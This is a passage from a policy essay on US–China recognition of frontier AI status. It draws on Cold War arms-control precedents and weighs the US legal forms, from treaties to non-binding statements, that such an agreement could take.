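Either country could add submarine missile tubes only by retiring older launchers. According to a summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States would have had to give up 54 old land-based missiles to reach 710 tubes, so its total would have stayed at 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could keep about 648 more launchers than the United States, or 38 percent more.

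Critics in Washington called this inequality. The agreement's defenders replied that launchers were only one measure of nuclear strength. The limits left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union, and American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. They also left out warheads. The United States was five years ahead in developing missiles that could send several warheads to different targets, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

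*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently drafted to help American officials defend the agreement, put the number of warheads on the main US land-based missiles at about 2,100 after modernization, up from 1,100. The higher figure matches 550 new missiles with three warheads each plus 450 older ones with one each. The drafters also had a better argument, that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. Nixon therefore gave up nothing he was about to build, and he stopped a Soviet programme that might otherwise have continued.

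Soviet officials could make the opposite calculation and say they needed the extra missiles to offset American bombers, bases and warheads, as well as the British and French nuclear forces. Each government could therefore tell its own public that the agreement was fair, and each used a different count to show it.

The agreement limited launchers but not warhead technology, and the American lead in warhead technology had offset the Soviet lead in launchers. This balance broke down during the 1970s, when Soviet engineers learned to put multiple warheads on their missiles, many of which were larger than the American ones and could carry more.

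Three days after SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations. In the text circulated by the United Nations, they recognized each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with peaceful relations. The agreed equality was very thin, because it covered security in general and gave neither country a specific duty. Nixon had recently agreed to similar language with China in the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, where both sides endorsed "equality and mutual benefit" as a rule for relations between states. Soviet leaders wanted a comparable document.

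The Soviets took the recognition of equality in the 1972 Basic Principles more seriously than the Americans did. Georgi Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, contrasted that recognition with the American "dogma" of needing military superiority in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*. A year after signing the Basic Principles, the two governments promised to respect "each other's equal security interests" in their next arms agreement, according to a text registered with the United Nations. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later described the Basic Principles as a standard of conduct rather than a legal contract. The historian Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the American SALT delegation, concluded that the two sides had never shared an understanding of what they had signed.

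A similar text on AI would create the same difficulty, probably sooner. Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" describes unilateral advantage fairly exactly.

### Jackson's amendment and the end of SALT II

Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, but Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, added an amendment to the approving resolution. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35.

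Senator Jackson distrusted the Soviet Union and was among the fiercest critics of SALT I, yet his amendment called for equal numbers rather than superiority. He got Congress to endorse equality as the American negotiating position because the United States was behind in the number of missiles, the measure that most people understood.

Support for détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow, declined over the next few years. In 1974 Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik persuaded Congress to deny normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to help Soviet Jews who wanted to leave. In January 1975 Moscow rejected its 1972 trade agreement with Washington rather than accept the condition. Later that year Cuban troops intervened in Angola with Soviet support, and American critics saw this as the pursuit of unilateral advantage that Brezhnev had renounced. Soviet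 officials could make the same complaint about Kissinger's successful effort to push them out of Egypt. In 1976, with Ronald Reagan challenging him for the Republican nomination, President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente".

By then Ford had met Jackson's condition, agreeing with Brezhnev on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. President Jimmy Carter signed a treaty based on them, SALT II, in June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limits each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 of these weapons at the time and the United States 2,283, so reaching 2,250 would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 and the United States 33.

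On those numbers SALT II was much better for the United States than SALT I, but it fared worse in the Senate. Critics now used different measures. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, objected that the Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles while the United States could build none of that size. He argued that those missiles, each carrying many warheads, could threaten most American silos. Carter's officials replied that American submarines and bombers would survive an attack on the silos, so a first strike would still be suicidal. They were probably right, but their answer was hard to explain, and American setbacks in the Middle East and Africa during the same years also hurt their case.

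The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by only 9 votes to 6. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, Carter asked the Senate in January to postpone the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

The invasion of Czechoslovakia had only delayed the NPT by about half a year. Part of the difference was timing, since Nixon was newly elected when he revived the NPT, whereas Carter faced an election within the year. Another reason was that the NPT mostly restricted other countries, while SALT II restricted American forces, and its opponents could argue that it left them weaker than Soviet forces.

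Even so, both governments broadly kept to the SALT II limits until 1986. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" and won the presidency in 1980 on a platform that promised military superiority, but he kept observing its limits for more than five years. In November 1985, he and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement that neither country would seek military superiority. The two governments had preserved equal terms without the treaty by making parallel promises, which needed no Senate vote. A president who wanted equal limits on AI could do the same, although a successor could abandon them as easily as Reagan eventually did.

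### Why Washington will not admit vulnerability to China

The United States has avoided acknowledging, even informally, that it and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, although mutual vulnerability with the Soviet Union was part of a ratified treaty for 30 years. Chinese experts have long asked American officials for this acknowledgment, partly because it would imply that Washington had stopped trying to escape Chinese retaliation.

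The main place to look for such an acknowledgement is the Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon sets out a president's nuclear policy:

- Barack Obama's review of 2010 proposed talks with China on "strategic stability", a term that in arms control usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. A companion review of missile defence added that American interceptors were not meant to upset the strategic balance with China.
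- Trump's review of 2018 concentrated on convincing Chinese leaders that they could not gain from a limited use of nuclear weapons.
- Joe Biden's review of 2022 warned that by the 2030s the United States would face two major nuclear powers at once, for the first time.

None of the three acknowledged mutual vulnerability with China, despite advice to do so. A State Department advisory board recommended in 2012 that both sides treat mutual vulnerability as a "fact of life", and a task force led by former defence secretary William Perry and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft had reached much the same view in 2009.

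Opponents of admitting that the United States cannot protect its cities from Chinese missiles have mostly worried about the effect in Asia. After such an admission, Japan might doubt that an American president would risk those cities to defend it, and Chinese leaders might feel freer to use conventional force, for example against Taiwan. Other opponents wanted to keep the option of limiting the damage from a Chinese attack with missile defences and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground. Congress would find it harder to justify funding these if the government had declared that they could not work.

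Washington also had little to gain from a statement about its vulnerability to China. Nixon had obtained a freeze on Soviet launchers in return for accepting parity, but this statement would not have secured any arms limits. When Trump invited China to join arms talks with Russia in 2020, Beijing refused on the grounds that its arsenal was far smaller.

I find that last reason more persuasive than the others. Chinese leaders know how many missiles they have, and Japan's government can count them too, so American silence hides nothing from either. The hope of limiting damage was more plausible in 2009, when only a few dozen Chinese missiles could reach the American mainland. By 2025 China had about 600 nuclear warheads and was filling large new fields of silos. But the case for silence doesn't depend entirely on the balance of forces, because allies may know that a fact is true and still be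 alarmed when Washington chooses to announce it.

### "New type of great-power relations"

Xi Jinping proposed a broader kind of recognition. He raised the idea of a new type of relationship between the two countries in Washington in February 2012, when he was vice president. As president, he presented it to Obama at Sunnylands, a California estate, in June 2013. His "new type of great-power relations" had three parts: no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and cooperation that benefits both sides.

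Few people could object to avoiding a war, but "mutual respect" was harder for an American president to endorse. Chinese officials took it to include respect for China's "core interests", among them its claim to Taiwan, so a president who endorsed the phrase might seem to have accepted that claim.

Obama's officials hoped to turn a Chinese slogan, a "new model of major-power relations", into practical cooperation on subjects such as climate change and North Korea. National Security Adviser Susan Rice said on 20 November 2013 that the United States sought to "operationalize" the model. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea that included islands administered by Japan, and Washington sent two B-52 bombers through it without notifying Beijing. The slogan made Japan uneasy and brought no visible restraint from China, and American officials had largely stopped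 using it by the end of 2014.

Washington dropped the phrase easily, but for about a year Chinese officials could tell other governments in Asia that the United States had accepted Beijing's terms.

### Trump's "G2"

The term "G2" began in the United States, where the economist C. Fred Bergsten promoted it in the 2000s. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's former national security adviser, argued for something similar in early 2009. Beijing's response was more mixed than Mira Rapp-Hooper's recollection suggests. In May 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao publicly said it was baseless and wrong to think that two countries could manage the world's affairs. A G2 would have given China rank, but China would also have had to share the blame for global problems and the cost of addressing them.

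Trump revived the term "G2" on 30 October 2025, posting just before he met Xi in Busan that "the G2 will be convening shortly". The Chinese foreign ministry again distanced itself from the term and spoke of multilateralism. That same day Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries and predicted that China's arsenal, then a distant third, would be "even within 5 years". His prediction came closer to announcing nuclear parity with China than any Nuclear Posture Review had. He made it while complaining about other countries' weapons, without offering China anything or consulting anyone who might have objected.

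Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, found "G-2 choreography but not G-2 architecture" in the May 2026 summit. She argues that Beijing wants status without the burden of enforcing order, and cites the war with Iran as an example. The White House announced that both leaders opposed an Iranian bomb and wanted the Strait of Hormuz reopened, whereas the Chinese statement focused on dialogue and a ceasefire. A nonproliferation-style agreement would give China the job of keeping frontier AI from everyone else. If Liu is right, China might welcome that job less than the rights of an AI holder.

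### "Strategic stability" in 2026

At the May summit, both governments said they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", to which the White House added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The American government had been describing the relationship in terms of "strategic stability" since February, according to the sociologist Junmin Wang in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026).

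The two governments meant different things by it. The American account was mostly about trade. It called two new boards, for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement, and listed Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's definition, as Liu describes it, was much closer to Xi's 2013 proposal. In that definition, stability required keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's core interests and way of development, and following the three joint communiqués that have governed relations since the 1970s. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue between the two countries.

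Neither version used the arms-control meaning, in which stability depends on both sides being able to retaliate. A Chinese official could still interpret the phrase as an admission of mutual vulnerability, while an American official could say it referred to trade, such as soybean sales. The ambiguity was useful to both governments, much as the unequal launcher counts in SALT I had been in 1972. But unlike the 2026 phrase, SALT I set numerical limits that bound each side regardless of what it told its public.

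Observers at Fudan University concluded from the summit that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor in AI for the first time. They cited Bessent's remark about "two AI superpowers", though he had ranked China second. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in the early 1960s, when it was widely called a superpower even though the United States had many more missiles.

### What moved Washington, and why AI may be different

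Washington accepted China's bomb and Soviet nuclear parity only after efforts to prevent them had failed or become too dangerous. American officials still have a way to hold China back in AI, and many expect it to work. The United States never controlled the Soviet Union's uranium, but it and its allies control the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials who think chip controls will soon widen the American lead over China have a reason to wait before conceding anything.

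China also has leverage through rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and many other parts. In the DigiChina forum, the analyst Paul Triolo described a pledge in Busan that neither side would take major new steps against the other, particularly chip or mineral controls. Junmin Wang wrote that the new boards address "mutual vulnerabilities" exposed by the trade and technology wars. Trump has therefore dealt with China as a country able to do serious economic harm, which is more than Washington has conceded in any Nuclear Posture Review. That ability gives Beijing some means of resisting prevention. It also gives both sides a reason for restraint, but it does little to settle who may hold frontier AI.

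Moscow's refusal of the trade terms in 1975 also has a recent parallel. In 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, on condition that the chips passed through the United States for testing and that the American government got a share of the revenue. Fudan's commentary argues that accepting would have meant recognizing Washington's authority over the supply chain. Lizzi Lee, another DigiChina contributor, suggests that China's leaders may have held back mainly to protect their own chip industry. Either way, the offer made China a licensed customer, which was not attractive to a government that wanted to be treated as an equal.

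The clearest similarity between the NPT and the planned AI protocol is a shared interest in keeping the technology from others. The Senate committee majority in 1968 saw the NPT as proof that Washington, London and Moscow had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Bessent similarly described the AI protocol as a way to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". But the NPT bound governments, while Bessent was talking about criminals and terrorists. The United States and China can cooperate against such groups without agreeing that Japan or France should go without frontier AI.

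Parity was also easier to accept in missiles than it would be in AI. Once each country could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, more missiles added relatively little, and Nixon could call his arsenal sufficient. In AI, officials and companies expect each improvement to bring further military and commercial gains, so it is hard to say how much is enough. Commercial rivalry adds to the difficulty, because Chinese companies compete with American ones to sell AI, whereas the Soviet Union was not selling missiles to the public.

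Senator Henry Jackson could demand equal limits as a tough position because the Soviet Union had more launchers. The United States leads in AI models and computing power, so a similarly hawkish senator today would see an equal cap as a concession to Beijing. That might change if China pulled ahead on a measure the public could follow, such as the ranking of the best model.

Negotiators would also have much less time. The NPT took about four years to negotiate and SALT II almost seven. The American lead in multiple warheads, which made SALT I tolerable, lasted roughly five years. As of December 2026, ChatGPT is only four years old, and the gap between the two countries' best models is only months. A bargain that depended on that gap could be out of date before negotiators finished it.

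## Which legal form recognition could take

A president who wanted to give China equal standing in AI could choose among four legal forms, and only a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could acknowledge China's right to frontier AI without Congress, but would need legislation from Congress to stop American companies from training larger models, whatever form the agreement took. A 1961 statute also restricts the president's power to accept binding limits on American arms without Congress, though it is unclear whether frontier AI counts as an armament. The second premise of the case against treaty status, that the law requires a vote that cannot be won and closes the ways around it, is therefore only partly true.

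### Forms that need a vote

If recognition took the form of a treaty, the president's officials would negotiate and sign the text, and the president would send it to the Senate for consent. The Foreign Relations Committee can delay a treaty for decades. Bill Clinton submitted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and the full Senate has never voted on it. Senators also often attach conditions to their consent. They could, for example, allow recognition to take effect only after the president had certified that American inspectors had access to Chinese data centres.

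The Constitution does not specify who can withdraw the United States from a treaty, and in practice presidents do it alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing Beijing, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, but no court has tested such a law.

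Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the SALT I limits on missile launchers and does for most large trade agreements. This takes a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate. A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate but doesn't need House approval. The main advantage of an ordinary law is that it can both approve the agreement and give the government the powers to carry it out.

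A later president can normally end such an agreement by giving the notice its text requires, though lawyers disagree about whether Congress must consent if it approved the agreement. Any licensing system the law had set up for large training runs would outlast the agreement.

### Forms the president can use alone

A president can make some binding agreements without a vote. The State Department recognizes three legal bases for them: an earlier treaty, a statute, and the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department has recently relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement that set up the Board of Peace.

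Courts have said little about how far this power extends. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that settled financial claims against foreign governments, partly because the settlements were connected with recognizing those governments. For other subjects, lawyers use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. An equal-rights agreement with China would fall into the uncertain category unless Congress passed a law against it. A later president could end the agreement under its terms without anyone's approval.

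A legally non-binding statement requires even less, only that the president or an official agree on a text with the other government. The United States has used this form for serious matters, including the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding it signed with Iran in June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. Any president can drop such a text without notice.

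### What Congress must be told

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents had been making agreements, some of them about military bases, without its knowledge. The act at first covered only binding agreements, but under a 2022 amendment the secretary of state must also report many non-binding texts to Congress.

Each month, the secretary must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the agreements that officials concluded in the previous month, with a detailed account of the legal authority for each. The secretary must report each agreement again when it takes effect and generally must publish it within 120 days of that date. Members of Congress therefore have time to object to an agreement that has been signed but is not yet in force, though the act gives them no right to approve any agreement.

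The department often misses these deadlines. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 311 texts that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 and found that 90 were late (*International Commitments*, 2026). One agreement reached Congress about five months after officials concluded it.

A non-binding text must be reported if it could significantly affect American foreign policy. The State Department's criteria include the text's importance to relations with another country and the public's interest in it, so the AI commitments of September 2026 very likely qualify. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI may not, because nobody has published a text, and the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but does not clearly require it for non-binding ones. The act also exempts non-binding texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed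 forces or the intelligence agencies. This exemption is large. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements after three law professors sued for the information.

Outside that exemption, the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can alone force disclosure of a non-binding text by requesting it in writing, which brings it under the act. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the department later handed over the diplomatic notes. A president who privately made a promise to China about AI therefore could not count on keeping it secret.

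### Whether frontier AI is an armament

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 is the statute most likely to hinder a president acting alone. *Policy formulation*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, bars any action under that act "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. Until 1994 the rule covered limits of any size.

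The statute allows approval by legislation, so it never requires 67 Senate votes. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties, but a declaration by one house does not change the statute.

Whether the rule covers frontier AI depends on the word "armaments", which Congress did not define. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* describe arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds", which suggests a broad reading. Supporters of that reading could add that the armed forces already use frontier models and that a cap on training would deny them better ones. They could also cite White House strategy documents, which treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

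The narrower reading is closer to ordinary English. A frontier model is a company's commercial product that writes software and answers questions. Armies depend on trucks too, but few people would call a limit on truck engines arms control. The narrower reading seems better for a general cap on training, although it would be harder to defend if the cap's declared purpose were to prevent a military advantage.

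Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding would keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. A binding agreement to do so would limit the armed forces directly, and strict terms could rule out whole classes of autonomous weapons. The need for Congress's approval might therefore be clearer for such an agreement than for a cap on the next commercial model.

Negotiators could also write a text that the statute doesn't cover. An article that only acknowledges China's right to build frontier AI would not limit the United States. A non-binding promise does not oblige the United States to do anything, which is how Reagan could keep observing the SALT II limits without a ratified treaty. A president could also argue that the statute covers only actions under an act of Congress, not agreements that rest on Article II alone. Opponents would reply that this reading defeats the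 purpose of the law, which is mainly to prevent a president from disarming the country without Congress. They would probably have the stronger argument, but a court might never hear it. Judges often refuse to decide such disputes between the president and Congress, so Congress would have to enforce the rule itself by withholding money or passing new laws.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has restricted contact with China on science more directly. Since 2011, the annual spending laws have included a condition, named after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, that keeps NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from most bilateral work with China. The fiscal year 2026 version, section 526 in the Congressional Record (2026), denies them money to work "bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies through any policy, programme, order or contract. Trump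 signed the spending law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

The amendment has two exceptions. Congress can pass a later law that specifically authorizes the work, or either agency can certify, after consulting the FBI, that an activity poses no risk of transferring to China any technology or data that matter to American security. The agency must also certify that it will not knowingly deal with officials the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to Congress at least 30 days before the activity, with an agenda and a list of the main participants.

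Congress has to renew the bar each year, and has done so under both parties. The fiscal year ended in September, and a stopgap funding law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

The amendment is more of a nuisance than a barrier to AI talks. It doesn't cover the State Department or the Treasury, whose secretary has been the public face of the talks. It also doesn't cover the Commerce Department, so CAISI could compare testing methods with a Chinese laboratory, though the same spending law requires the department to tell Congress every quarter about its employees' official travel to China. The amendment does cover the White House science office, which is awkward because the office's director, Michael Kratsios,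 helped write the AI Action Plan and would be a natural negotiator.

Even the director of the White House science office could probably attend talks with Chinese officials. In 2011 the office asked the Justice Department whether its director could still meet them under a 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, despite a ban on spending for such meetings. The department answered in *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) that Congress cannot use its control of spending to decide whom the president sends to talk to foreign governments. It applied this to preparation, travel, translation, and even small gifts and meals for Chinese visitors. Congress's auditors disagreed, and concluded the following month that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials.

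The Justice Department conceded that Congress may restrict how an agreement is carried out and change its effects in American law. For example, it said Congress could refuse to fund a conference where American companies would work out how to meet energy-efficiency targets that the office had negotiated with China. Similarly, Congress probably can't stop officials from discussing AI training limits with China, but it can refuse to pay for the inspectors who would check compliance.

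### What *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* gives the president

The strongest ruling on presidential recognition is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can formally recognize a foreign state or government, and that Congress cannot force the president to contradict that decision in an official document. The case concerned a 2002 law that let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to do this because the United States then recognized no country's sovereignty over the city, and the parents of a boy called Menachem Zivotofsky sued. The Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

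This ruling seems at first to help a president who wants to recognize China as a frontier AI power. The majority reasoned that foreign governments need one clear answer about which governments the United States considers legitimate, and that only the president can give it. One could say the same about which countries may build frontier AI. A separate Congressional Research Service report, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), noted that the reasoning could arguably help the executive branch in later foreign affairs disputes.

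But the justices defined recognition narrowly, as accepting that an entity qualifies as a state, that a regime is its effective government, or that territory belongs to it. The United States settled the first two points for China in 1979, and a right to train large models falls outside all three. The Court also declined to accept the government's broader claim that the president has exclusive power over diplomatic relations in general. The majority added that recognition may be "a hollow act" without measures such as easier trade, which require action by the Senate or the whole Congress.

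The ruling therefore probably does not extend to a status in AI. If Congress ordered the State Department to describe China as a foreign adversary in every document on AI, the department would surely object, but *Zivotofsky* would not settle the case in its favour. This limit hardly matters for declared recognition, because a president needs no special authority to call China a leading AI power in a speech. It matters more for an agreement that changes trade rules or regulates companies, where Congress has powers of its own.

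### The nuclear agreement that waited until 1998

In July 1985 the Reagan administration signed an agreement that would let American companies sell reactors and nuclear fuel to China, but Congress held it up for more than twelve years. The agreement wasn't a treaty, and under the Atomic Energy Act it would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified, among other things, that the two countries had arrangements to ensure China used American equipment only for peaceful purposes. American officials suspected China of helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certifications. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required a further assurance that China was not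 helping other countries get nuclear weapons.

In 1997 China promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton made the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement went into operation that March. China had been a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the NPT throughout, but Congress didn't allow nuclear trade on the basis of that status. Members wanted China to change its conduct, and they could wait because China wanted the reactors.

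Congress could treat an AI agreement that passed through both houses the same way. For example, it could approve the agreement but delay its implementation until the president certified that Chinese companies had stopped unauthorized distillation of American models. A president can sign such an agreement in good faith and, like Reagan, leave office before it has any effect.

### What happened to the Iran deal

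The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows what a president can agree to without a treaty and how long such an agreement may last. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment for a period of years in return for sanctions relief. China was also a party, along with Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The Obama administration told Congress that the text was an unsigned set of political commitments.

During the negotiations with Iran, Congress passed a review law by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. It required Obama to submit any deal to Congress and barred him from lifting Congress's sanctions during a review period, which ended up lasting 60 days. Congress could pass a resolution rejecting the deal, but Obama could veto the resolution. Thirty-four senators could then save the deal by upholding his veto, whereas the same number could have blocked a treaty. Obama didn't need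 the veto, because in September 2015 42 senators prevented a final vote on the resolution.

The Iran nuclear deal took full effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. Trump could leave without asking Congress, and he could restore the sanctions quickly because Obama had only suspended them and the laws behind them were still in force. In March 2015, before the deal was reached, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement. The other parties stayed in, but Iran lost most of the economic benefit and began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits in 2019.

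Chinese negotiators took part in the deal and saw all of this happen. If Washington offered them relief from chip controls in return for inspections, they would have good reason to ask how long the relief would last. Most of those controls are regulations that the Commerce Department can loosen without Congress and tighten again just as easily.

### One text in four forms

Suppose the two governments agreed on a short text with three articles:

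1. Each country recognizes the other's right to develop and use frontier AI.
2. Neither country will allow a training run above an agreed size, and each will admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres.
3. Either country may leave on six months' notice.

| Form | Who could stop it | Would Article 2 bind American companies? | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The Senate committee, or 34 senators | Only after a separate law | Six months' notice |
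| Law passed by both houses | A majority of the House, or usually 41 senators | Yes, if the law provides for it | Six months' notice, but the law stays until repeal |
| President alone | Nobody at signature; Congress afterwards | No | Six months' notice |
| Non-binding statement | Nobody at signature; Congress could deny money for it | No | At any time |

As a treaty, the text would have to pass the committee and then win a two-thirds vote in the full Senate. Congress would still have to pass a law to carry out Article 2, because the government has no general power to forbid a training run or send foreign inspectors into a private data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a similar law, which Congress passed in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate consented to the treaty. That law let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress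 added such a clause to an AI law, China could claim the same exception, and both countries would have the same right to keep inspectors out of the data centres that mattered most.

Congress could settle all of this in a single bill by approving the text by law. Members could also amend the bill, perhaps by adding certifications like those of 1985. This version would probably have the most lasting effect inside the United States. A new president could give notice under Article 3, but American companies would remain under the training limit until Congress repealed it, even while Chinese companies were free of theirs. Opponents would therefore ask for a clause that ended the law along with the agreement.

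A president acting alone could probably make the promise in Article 1. The promise would not cancel the chip controls, though China would argue that a right to develop frontier AI is worth little if the other party is trying to prevent it. Article 2 would be harder, because opponents would cite the 1961 act and the president would lack the means to carry out the promise. In 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, an old law on industrial supplies, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order did not go as far as forbidding such runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A president who signed Article 2 anyway might put the United States in breach of international law the first time a company exceeded the limit.

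As a non-binding statement, the text could take effect the day the two presidents announced it. Article 3 would be unnecessary, and American companies could follow Article 2 or ignore it. If Trump issued the statement early in 2027, he could keep to it for at most about two years, until his term ended in January 2029. The next president might keep to it for a while, as Trump stayed in the Iran deal for nearly sixteen months.

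In all of these versions, even a ratified treaty, China's right in Article 1 would end when either country left, because the text has only two parties. China's status could outlast an American withdrawal only in a nonproliferation-style agreement that other states had also joined. But those states would be giving up frontier AI, and a country that closes its laboratories and loses its researchers can't easily start again. They would have little reason to give it up in exchange for a statement that might not outlast the president who made it, so a president may end up needing the Senate mainly because the other countries insist on its approval.

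## What Congress would accept

Congress would probably tolerate AI talks with China and might pass a law giving both countries the same narrow duties, but a treaty making China a lawful holder of frontier AI would be very hard to get through the Senate. The third premise of the case against treaty status, that Congress is too hostile to China, is therefore too broad. In September 2026 dozens of Democrats asked the Trump administration to negotiate with Beijing over AI. But none of them asked for equal status for China, and some of them want to cut China off from American chips. Even with the large Senate majority Democrats will have from January 2027, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes.

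### Who has asked for an agreement

Most of the requests came in the days before Xi's state visit. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland urged Trump to seek a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use frontier models. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and wanted technical means of checking that each side complied. They cited US-Soviet arms agreements as evidence that rivals can make such agreements.

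The senators argued that an agreement would be good for America's position. "Protecting American safety and leadership in AI will require international cooperation," they wrote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also predicted that any guardrails the two countries developed would become the global standard. Beijing would then help write the world's AI rules, which the AI Action Plan was meant to prevent.

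A mutual pause would be a fairly strong form of agreed equality, since both countries would have to stop. It might still be easier to defend in the Senate than an equal cap on training, because it would roughly preserve the American lead, at least at first.

Five days earlier, Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their aims as shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, contact between researchers, and action on the "proliferation of advanced AI capability to third parties". That last aim is the closest any group in Congress has come to proposing a nonproliferation-style agreement. But "third parties" could equally mean terrorists or countries such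 as Japan, and the House members did not propose that other states forgo frontier AI.

The members of Congress did call the United States and China "the two countries developing the most capable AI systems in the world". If Rubio had written that in a joint statement with Beijing, it would have been declared recognition. The members gave it as a reason for talking, and did not say there whether China was entitled to its position or whether America should stay ahead.

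Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, went further and asked for a treaty. He had invited three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American laboratories in slowing down, and none had answered by his 22 September deadline. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), he then wrote to them that each refusal strengthened the case for "a binding and enforceable AI treaty between our governments". He asked whether they would admit independent inspectors and help develop ways to verify an agreement.

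Khanna thinks American leadership would not help in the worst case. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he told the companies. But in the same letters he accused them of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses and of illicitly distilling American models, and he separately urged American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring Chinese laboratories. He seems to want the kind of treaty that Washington made with Moscow, which did not require either side to think well of the other.

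Khanna also led a hearing on 23 September about a possible binding agreement. One witness, Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). The House Select Committee on China's official list, *Hearings*, shows no hearing on that date, so this was very likely a "shadow hearing", which the minority party can hold without the committee's authority. Khanna held another in December on AI and cyber risks from the US–China rivalry, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). Members can use such hearings to get a subject into the news, but not to compel witnesses or send a bill to the House.

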